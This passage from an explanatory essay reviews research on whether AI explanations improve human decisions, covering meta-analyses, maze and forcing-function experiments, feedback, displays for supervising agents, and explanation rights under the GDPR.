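Another difficulty is that no two real scans are identical, so an ideal reasoner could memorise from the records which patient was ill and score perfectly. That would make the theoretical value far too high. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar scans and check that what they learn from one half of the data also works on the other half. The calculated limit depends on this grouping, so it is an estimate.

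The researchers applied the method to hospital records and chest X-rays and estimated a theoretical value of 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of the score without the X-rays. On their own, explanations that showed a similar case carried more information about the illness than LIME or SHAP, but all carried far less than the X-rays. This shows that the calculation is feasible, but it isn't evidence about biopsies. The researchers inferred the "disease", a heart problem, from blood tests, and in place of doctors' decisions they used a set of rules applied to radiologists' reports.

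Some readers of Hullman's post objected that explanations can matter in ways the score leaves out. One pointed out that radiologists who are held responsible for their decisions may refuse to use a black box, however accurate, so an explanation could be useful because it persuades them to use the tool at all. Another imagined an AI counsellor that accurately advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If she learns that she would regret it because of how the physics department treats women, she may enrol out of indignation. Judged by likely regret, the explanation made her decision worse, but she may disagree. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases in which the score doesn't reflect everything people value.

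### Two earlier experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues used their framework to reanalyse two experiments in which people classified texts with the help of a model. In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the part of Bansal and colleagues' experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative.

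All the explanations in the deception experiment improved people's accuracy. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised it by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10).

Random highlighting brought most of the improvement that real highlighting did, even though it contains no information about the model or the review. The confidence intervals overlap, so the real highlights may have been only slightly better than the random ones. Guo and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps people took any highlighting as a sign of competence and followed the advice more often, or perhaps it made them read more carefully. Either way, comparing an explanation with no explanation can't show that the explanation's content helped, so experimenters should also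 test a meaningless explanation.

Without explanations, people's decisions in this experiment captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room to improve. In the experiment on positive and negative reviews, by contrast, explanations hardly changed accuracy. The effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from 0 to 1 percentage point for book reviews and from −2 to 0 percentage points for beer reviews.

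Guo and colleagues find this unsurprising, because nearly all of these explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions hadn't already captured. They write that their framework would have predicted the failure if applied before the experiment, but they made this claim after they knew the result. It is also hard to reconcile with the other experiment, where random highlighting contained no information either but came with a gain of 7 points. They also say that an explanation can help people extract more from the text itself, so its information content is an imperfect guide to its effect.

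The theoretical figures for the deception experiment are also based on recreated explanations. The published data didn't include the explanations participants saw, so Guo and colleagues generated new ones by following Lai and Tan's instructions.

### Pooling the results of many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. The experiments usually measure different things, such as the share of correct diagnoses or the size of an error, so researchers first convert each result into a common unit called an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differ. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 means an improvement of 5 points. The two main meta-analyses on this subject use a version called Hedges'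 *g*, which corrects for small samples.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether people and AI do better together than apart. It covered 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Later writers sometimes confuse these numbers, as Guo and colleagues do when they describe the work as a meta-analysis of 370 studies.

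On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). There was therefore no average synergy, defined as performance better than either the person or the AI achieved alone. If only accuracy had mattered, it would have been better on average to let the stronger of the two decide alone.

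The invented example of 100 scans shows how both results can be true. The doctors alone would have been right 70 times and the model alone 80 times. With the model's advice, the doctors were right 79 times, because they rejected 7 of its wrong answers but also 8 of its right ones.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for synergy. It depends on whether each side corrects the other's errors often enough to outweigh the correct answers that get lost. In seven clinical case studies, they also observed what they call a dominance trap, in which a much more accurate algorithm made synergy harder to achieve because people corrected it less.

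Vaccaro and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

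Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected whether people and AI together beat the better of the two, or whether they beat people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to spend less time on these features and more on which tasks people and machines should share, and how.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than their evidence. Experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in tasks, participants and models, which could hide a modest effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations work differently with different kinds of AI, but had too few experiments to test this. A later reanalysis of the same papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests that results with explanations depend on whether participants get feedback on their decisions. The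 experiments ended by mid-2023, so they don't measure how people work with the language models of 2026.

### What explanations add to advice

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles that compared explained advice with the same kind of advice without explanations, or with no help at all.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
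| Advice with an explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explained advice improves it by about 5 points over no help, but by less than 1 point over the same advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. (The two figures come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other would give only a rough idea of what the advice contributes.)

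In an earlier analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect of adding explanations to advice at 0.07, which is similar to Haag's estimate. They had only nine articles, and the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so they couldn't rule out a moderate benefit or some harm. Haag had more data and obtained a much narrower range.

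An average can hide large differences between experiments. Researchers measure this heterogeneity as the percentage of variation in results beyond what they would expect from chance differences between samples of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues found 97.7% for synergy, so the true effects differed between experiments and the average describes few of them well. In Haag's analysis, the figure was 86% when comparing explained advice with no help and 50% when comparing it with advice alone.

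The percentage doesn't measure how far apart the effects are, so Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another, similar study would probably fall. For adding explanations to advice, it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. Even though the average effect is close to zero, a hospital that adds explanations to the advice its doctors receive could see them do noticeably better or worse.

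Haag's larger collection suggests that such extremes are unusual. When he removed the five most extreme comparisons, the percentage fell from 50 to 15, and the average effect barely changed, at 0.10. Removing outliers is bound to make the remaining results look more alike, but the drop shows that a few comparisons account for most of the disagreement. In the rest, explanations seem to have had a fairly consistent and very small effect.

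An experiment has a high risk of bias if its design or reporting could have distorted the result. Haag assessed this with a standard set of questions that medical researchers use for randomised trials. The questions cover, for example, how the researchers assigned participants to groups, and whether they excluded some afterwards or reported only some of their results. Researchers who choose which participants to exclude after seeing the data may find an effect that isn't there.

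Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations. The average effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only four studies had a high risk, but without them the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06). Haag was also fairly lenient, rating the risk as low if the only problem was that the researchers hadn't published an analysis plan in advance.

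The low-risk result does not rule out a small effect of explanations in either direction. Its confidence interval runs from a small loss to a gain of 0.14, which corresponds to 1.4 percentage points in the example. A gain of that size would matter a great deal in a screening programme that reads a million scans a year, but it would not be the large improvement that advocates of explanations have often promised.

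The kind of explanation didn't clearly matter either. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. For instance, a counterfactual might help someone exploring how to get a different result but distract someone who has to classify cases quickly. This is plausible, though he can't test it with his data.

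He also had to leave out a lot of research to make the studies comparable. His analysis covers only tasks in which each answer is right or wrong, so it excludes estimates such as apartment prices. He also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, since they could have applied what they learned in one condition to the other. Accuracy was the only outcome, so an explanation that saved doctors half their time without changing their accuracy would count as having no effect.

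Neither Haag nor Vaccaro and colleagues estimated how much anyone could have gained in each experiment. Their averages therefore combine tasks like the deception experiment, in which people had a lot of room to improve, with tasks like judging book reviews, in which explanations could help little. A small average could mean that explanations rarely help, or that researchers often test them on tasks where they can't. To tell which, researchers would have to estimate the theoretical and complementary values for every experiment and pool only those with room for improvement.

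### Whether participants had enough information to decide well

Many of these experiments also gave participants too little information to work out the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers cannot call people's decisions flawed unless participants had that information. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

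Their standard depends on what people knew when they decided, not on what happened later. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, someone who takes an umbrella has made a good decision even if it stays dry. An experimenter who counts that decision as a mistake is measuring luck as well as judgement.

This affects how to interpret the measures of reliance in the previous section, which count a switch from a correct answer to wrong advice as overreliance. If a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor is unsure, it is sensible for her to follow it, even though she will sometimes give up a correct answer as a result. The advice does harm in those cases, but they aren't evidence that she used it badly.

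Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and half of the participants also see a LIME explanation. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They know the AI is right about 80% of the time and see its confidence in each prediction, but nobody tells them how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure means. The experimenters find that people with explanations follow wrong advice more often, and conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

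A simpler version shows why that conclusion would be premature. Suppose that participants know only the figure of 80%, and that the AI makes these predictions for 100 flights:

| AI's prediction | Flights | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 75 | 70 |
| Delayed | 25 | 10 |

The AI is right 80 times in 100, as participants were told. But when it predicts a delay, it is right only 10 times in 25, so the best decision is to ignore the warning and book. A participant who knows only the overall figure will reasonably assume that a predicted delay is 80% likely and refuse to book. In 15 of the 25 cases, the experimenters will record that she followed wrong advice, but it would be unfair to blame her judgement, because her mistake comes from what they told her.

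Experimenters sometimes deliberately include many cases that a good model got wrong, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues did with hotel reviews. If participants reasonably believe that the model is as accurate as usual, they will follow it more than they should.

When participants do have enough information, researchers can try to find out where their decisions go wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four possibilities. In the biopsy case, a doctor may have the wrong idea of how common the illness is, or may misread the display. She may also read it correctly but change her mind by too much or too little. Or she may judge the patient's chances correctly and still choose the wrong action, perhaps because she is tired. An explanation that makes the scan easier to read could help a doctor who misreads it, but not a doctor who thinks the illness is twice as common as it is. She needs the correct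 figure, which is much easier to provide than an explanation.

Participants also need to know how the researchers will judge them. If an experiment pays people for each correct answer but the researchers count a missed illness as five times worse than a needless biopsy, people who did what they were paid to do will appear to have made poor decisions. Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same scoring for payment and analysis, telling participants what it is, and comparing their results with the best possible score.

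These problems don't completely invalidate the pooled comparisons. If researchers assign people to groups at random and those with explanations are no more accurate, the explanations didn't improve accuracy in that experiment, whatever the participants knew. But the researchers can't infer why, or whether people would have used the same explanations better if they had understood the task. Real doctors often don't know a model's error rates or how common an illness is among their patients, so an experiment that supplies these figures may overestimate how well explanations will work in a clinic. Researchers should test people both with and without the figures, since a hospital can give them to its doctors if the tests show they help.

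## Conditions under which explanations help: checking, feedback and displays

Explanations add little to decisions on average, but they help a great deal in some situations. Researchers' best-supported account is that an explanation helps when it makes checking the machine's advice easier than solving the problem. People may also need to learn how earlier decisions turned out, and to think about a case before they accept advice on it. Operators who supervise a running system must also keep up with it while it acts.

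### Checking the machine's answer

Suppose a program reports that there is a way through a large maze. Without an explanation, a person can either believe the program or solve the maze herself. If the program draws its route, she can follow it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld use this example in *In Search of Verifiability* to argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the machine's answer. In many computational problems, finding a solution may take an enormous amount of work but checking one is quick.

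If checking is perfect, even a poor adviser is useful. The person accepts every correct answer and solves the remaining cases herself, so her accuracy becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

where *a* is the machine's accuracy and *h* is her own. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into a thousand categories and is right 80% of the time. With advice that is right only 10% of the time, she would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. (This assumes that she does equally well on the images the machine gets wrong.)

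The same form of explanation may let people check an answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to check whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and all five showed synergy. Of the 24 where it didn't, 21 showed no synergy. The other three did, but people performed just as well with only the machine's recommendation and confidence score. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the results were already known, so the pattern needs independent tests.

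Fok and Weld think people can rarely catch a model's mistakes by spotting a bad reason in its explanation, although designers often hope they will. An example of a bad reason is a lung cancer model highlighting a mark outside the lung. Wrong advice often comes with a believable reason, and right advice sometimes comes with a bad one. Even a doctor who correctly rejects the advice still has to diagnose the patient from scratch.

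People must make many important decisions before anyone can check whether they are right. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one repays and the other doesn't, and the loan officer could not have learned from any explanation which one would repay. In the biopsy case, the doctor can check that the lump has an irregular edge, but can find out whether it is cancer only by having the tissue examined.

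### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea on mazes with 731 online participants. They expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a wrong answer, much as recruiters do in Dell'Acqua's model. In that model, an explanation that made checking easy enough would lead even a fairly confident recruiter to check the advice.

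Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. People who saw it also chose the right exit more often. It made no detectable difference in 10-by-10 mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. The result for 25-by-25 mazes was inconclusive, though the estimate was in the direction of a benefit.

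In a second experiment, people got the same routes in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace them on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as much as people who had no explanation. The words and the line contained the same information, so the difference must come from how hard that information was to use. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted the wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

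In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Another 76 people could choose between full pay with only the AI's suggestion and lower pay with both the suggestion and the route. They gave up more pay for the route in medium mazes than in small ones, a difference of about 17% of the full rate. They also gave up more for the highlighted route than for the written one, a difference of about 19% of the full rate.

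These experiments are the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without any other change to the task. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because anyone who followed the line would find the mistake where it crossed a wall. A heat map on a scan has no comparable sign of error. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the stakes were low and that some participants enjoyed the puzzles, so busy doctors may behave differently.

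Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without revealing the answer. A doctor who is warned that the model is often wrong about scans like this one still doesn't know whether the lump is cancer, but she may make a better decision by relying more on what the patient told her. Their reanalysis of the hotel review experiment also counts against Fok and Weld's view, because highlighting words improved people's accuracy even though the highlights couldn't show whether a review was fake.

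The disagreement is partly about what counts as help. Fok and Weld are looking for synergy, and the people in the hotel review experiment improved without achieving it. Guo and colleagues count any improvement over people's performance without the explanation as help. By that standard, Fok and Weld's "only" is too strong. Their evidence still suggests that people who can't check a machine's answers will rarely outperform a machine that is more accurate than they are.

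### Learning from results

A doctor who finds out a week later that a lump was benign may gradually learn which explanations tend to accompany a wrong score. Participants in most experiments can't learn this way because nobody tells them whether they were right.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, by Julian Berger and colleagues, examines the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Participants received feedback on results during the main task in only ten of them. The table shows estimated synergy from the 2026 version of the analysis. A negative number means that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the ranges in which the true average probably lies.

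| Experiments | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Assuming accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people who saw explanations scored about 3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone when they got no feedback, and about 3 points above it when they did. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback helps people learn when the AI is reliable, and that explanations give them something to connect with its successes and failures.

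The idea that feedback makes explanations more useful is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the estimate rests on 24 results from only four papers, compared with 148 results for explanations without feedback. In one of the four papers, by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other features of the experiments added one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But none of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so something else about these experiments may explain the difference.

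People adjust to feedback on a model's accuracy, but much less than would be reasonable. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants learned halfway through how often the model had been right. Participants who had seen it get 55% of cases right then agreed with it about 75% of the time, compared with 85–90% for those who had seen it get every case right.

Good feedback is also hard to get. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its loan officers can discover that the model approves bad borrowers but not that it rejects good ones. Even the feedback on approved loans may take years to arrive. A hospital could avoid a similar delay by having doctors practise on old scans and showing them the biopsy result after each decision.

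### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out", a pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgement and make people think the case through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them decide before seeing the advice, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

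| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did far worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right about three quarters of the time, the table implies that people in the forcing designs did roughly five percentage points worse when its advice was correct. As Vasconcelos and colleagues also note, thinking first made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

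Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to perform worst with the versions they liked and trusted most, so a hospital that asks its doctors which display they prefer may well choose the wrong one. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, the forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. For people who don't enjoy such work, it rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

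### Evidence in place of a recommendation

A designer can also leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that people form the hypotheses and the machine give them evidence for and against each one. A doctor might ask what evidence supports a diagnosis of cancer, and then what evidence supports a harmless cyst. She can't just agree with the machine, because it hasn't given her a diagnosis. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be better for some purposes, such as making very large numbers of decisions.

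One way to produce this evidence is to calculate its weight:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | hypothesis false) ]

Suppose 60% of malignant lumps have an irregular edge, compared with 15% of benign ones. The ratio is 4, so its logarithm is positive and the edge is evidence for cancer. If 30% of malignant lumps are as small as this one, compared with 60% of benign ones, the ratio is 0.5 and the size is evidence against cancer. If the two features are unrelated within each group, their combined ratio is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which doubles the odds of cancer. The doctor can see how strongly each feature counts and that the two conflict, which a single score would hide.

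Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared this approach with giving a recommendation and with giving only an explanation. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than either other group, but they rejected good advice slightly more often than people who received a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to photographs of skin, showing evidence for and against several diagnoses, but a working demonstration can't show whether doctors would diagnose better with it.

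*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of fact-checking, supports the same idea. It tested a program that checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's language model Gemini. The program searched the web, collected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the program's confidence was lowest, its accuracy was 60.5%, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the program's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

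Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the program's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better where the program was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people got about 85% of the difficult sentences right. This is a rare example of synergy on a realistic task where the machine is better than people on average. The result also fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a quotation from a reliable source lets raters check the sentence themselves.

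As the raters improved with practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading displays began to do harm. A one-hour experiment may therefore make a display look useful when experienced staff would do better without it.

### Paying people to think

If people follow bad advice to save effort, an employer could pay them to make the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that even someone who knows exactly how accurate she and the machine are may have good reason to defer to it too often. She maximises her payoff by accepting the advice whenever

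P(machine right) ≥ P(person right) − λ / (γ + β)

where λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and her effort is worth 1 penny to her. The last term is then 1/6, so if she would be right 80% of the time, she will still defer to a machine that is right 64% of the time. Higher stakes reduce the problem, as the 50-cent mazes suggested. So does a bonus for solving the case correctly without the machine.

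Holstein and colleagues tested bonus payments on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence plus a 3-pence bonus for each image they solved correctly themselves. A third group earned 3 pence plus a 6-pence bonus that applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

The bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer without trying the image themselves. The first group did this about half the time, compared with 13% for those who could always earn a bonus and 20% for those with the targeted bonus. Some of this independence was fake. People admitted choosing to "solve" an image and then entering the AI's answer to collect the money. The targeted bonus also increased mental load, and people offered it got through fewer images.

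Accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the constant bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but that is hard to believe. With 60 people in each group, the reported effect of the targeted bonus (0.09 standard deviations) would normally give a *t* value of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. They gave some participants more weight than others, and the calculation may have counted those weights as extra participants. The experiment shows that pay changes how often people defer to a machine, but not that it improves their decisions.

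### Displays for people who supervise a running system

A doctor can usually spend a few minutes on one score, but an operator who supervises several drones has to follow what they are all doing and step in before something goes wrong. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of information for displays used by such operators. The first covers what the system is doing, including its goals, current actions and plans. The second covers the reasons for this behavior, including the limits the system must work within. The third covers its predictions of what will happen next and how uncertain they are.

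The scheme follows Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people notice the facts of a situation, understand what they mean and anticipate what will happen next. In 2023 Endsley distinguished transparency, which helps an operator understand the system when she has to act, from explanation, which typically comes afterwards and helps her understand better how the system works in general. If an autopilot suddenly starts a descent, the pilot needs to know immediately what it is doing, but a full account of its reasons can wait until she has landed, when it may help her anticipate the same behaviour on another flight.

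Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested Chen's levels in an experiment published in 2016. Operators directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and the software recommended a best plan and a backup for each mission. Each operator completed eight missions with the first level of information, eight with reasons added, and eight with forecasts and uncertainty as well. The software recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intentions. Operators chose better plans as the display became more transparent, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

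That experiment suited transparency well because the operators had information that the software lacked, so when they saw its reasons they could notice what it had left out. More information doesn't always help. In a study of people supervising a convoy, Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues found that operators became less complacent when they saw the software's reasons, but more complacent again when they also saw details whose meaning was unclear. A later review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, which covered safety-critical work, found that transparency had promising effects on awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where operators expect something to go wrong fairly soon.

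AI agents have turned many office workers into supervisors of this kind. An agent often writes a plan, asks a person to approve it, and then carries it out. In 2025, Gaole He and colleagues published an experiment in which 248 people used language-model agents for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. This worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved while the agent carried it out. But plausible plans easily misled people about how much to trust the agent. A plan is also harder to check than a route through a maze, since a step like "pay the outstanding balance" can look right even if the agent is about to use the wrong account.

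Designers have begun to add forcing functions to execution plans. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several for an AI writing assistant. Like Buçinca and colleagues' work, it describes how a design needs enough friction to make people think, but too much can overload them, slow them down or reduce their trust. If an agent asks people for approval forty times a day, they will probably start to give it without checking.

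Logs of what an agent has done raise a similar problem. Jain and colleagues cite research in which showing people each step of a machine's work reduced blind reliance but could also make them reject good results. Their own findings suggest that the log is better used to show the evidence for each recommendation without the agent's argument for it. The council's agent that reviews housing payments would then show the tenant's recorded address and its date beside the proposal to reclaim her money, so an official could see in seconds that the address was four years old.

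The table summarises the four conditions.

| Condition | What the designer must provide | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than solving | Something people can test for themselves, such as a route or a quotation from a reliable source | Good for puzzles and factual questions, weak for medicine and lending |
| People learn from results | Quick and accurate feedback, or practice on old cases with known results | Suggestive, from a few studies that didn't assign feedback at random |
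| People think before they accept advice | A first judgement, a delay, or evidence without a recommendation | Good for reducing overreliance, mixed for overall accuracy |
| The display suits live supervision | Current actions, reasons and forecasts while there is still time to act | Fairly good in simulators, early for AI agents |

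## What an explanation gives the person affected, and what it does not

Better displays and quicker feedback help the doctor, loan officer or official who makes a decision. The person affected usually learns of the decision afterwards, often by letter. An explanation can then improve the decision only if that person can use it to get the decision changed.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 points. One applicant gets 20 points for income, 6 for years in her job, 16 for low debts and 10 for her payment record. That makes 52, so the bank refuses her. A clean payment record would have earned her 25 points, but her file contains a missed payment. She might want any of four things, and each requires different information.

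| What she wants | What the bank needs to tell her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the refusal | She scored 52, the bank requires 60, and the missed payment cost her 15 points | Make sense of the result |
| To correct an error | The facts in her file, where each came from and how much it counted | Notice that the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, and that without it she would have 67 points |
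| To change a future result | Paying off her credit card would add 8 points | Pay it off and apply again with 60 points |
| To hold someone to account | Who chose the scoring rules, what evidence supports them, who checks the files and who can reverse a refusal | Complain, appeal or sue |

Contestability is her ability to challenge this decision and have the bank reconsider it. Recourse is her ability to get a better result next time by changing her own circumstances. Both matter for the self-advocacy that Vredenburgh defends, but an explanation that helps with one can get in the way of the other. This applicant would have got the loan if she had paid off her card, or if the bank had not attributed a stranger's missed payment to her. If the bank mentions only the card, she may spend a year paying it off and never discover the bank's mistake.

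Which of these she hears about can depend on how the software searches. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, hoped that they would help people understand decisions, contest them and get different ones in future. Their method looks for the altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

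Here x is her real application, f(x′) is the score of the altered one, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. A large λ forces the search to reach the required score, while the d term keeps the changes small.

Whoever designs d decides which changes count as small. A designer who wants to give useful advice will normally rule out changes to the past, since nobody can undo a missed payment. The software will then never identify the one fact in this file that is wrong. The bank could solve this by running two searches, one limited to things she can change and one covering every fact it used.

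### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law on explanations is based on a person's ability to contest a decision. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk.

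Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. When CK asked for this information, the company told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score the company disclosed to her suggested very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that had led to her being refused the contract.

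An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company still has to explain the decision even if its system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

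The Court reasoned that people need the information to exercise their GDPR rights to give their point of view and contest the decision. It is hard to argue against a refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

The word "actually" means that the company has to explain the assessment the phone operator relied on, including why it differed from the favourable score CK saw. A plausible account of some other calculation won't do. CK may not be able to check the account herself, though. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when a business secret was at stake, and the Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. Similar disclosure to a court would have let a judge examine the weights that Northpointe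 kept secret in *State v. Loomis*.

The judgment has two weaknesses from CK's point of view. The first is that a counterfactual explanation may satisfy it and still leave a mistake in her file undiscovered, although she can use a separate right to see her data. The second is how long the case took. An Austrian court had ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought the company had done enough. The Court of Justice gave its answer more than five years after the Austrian ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

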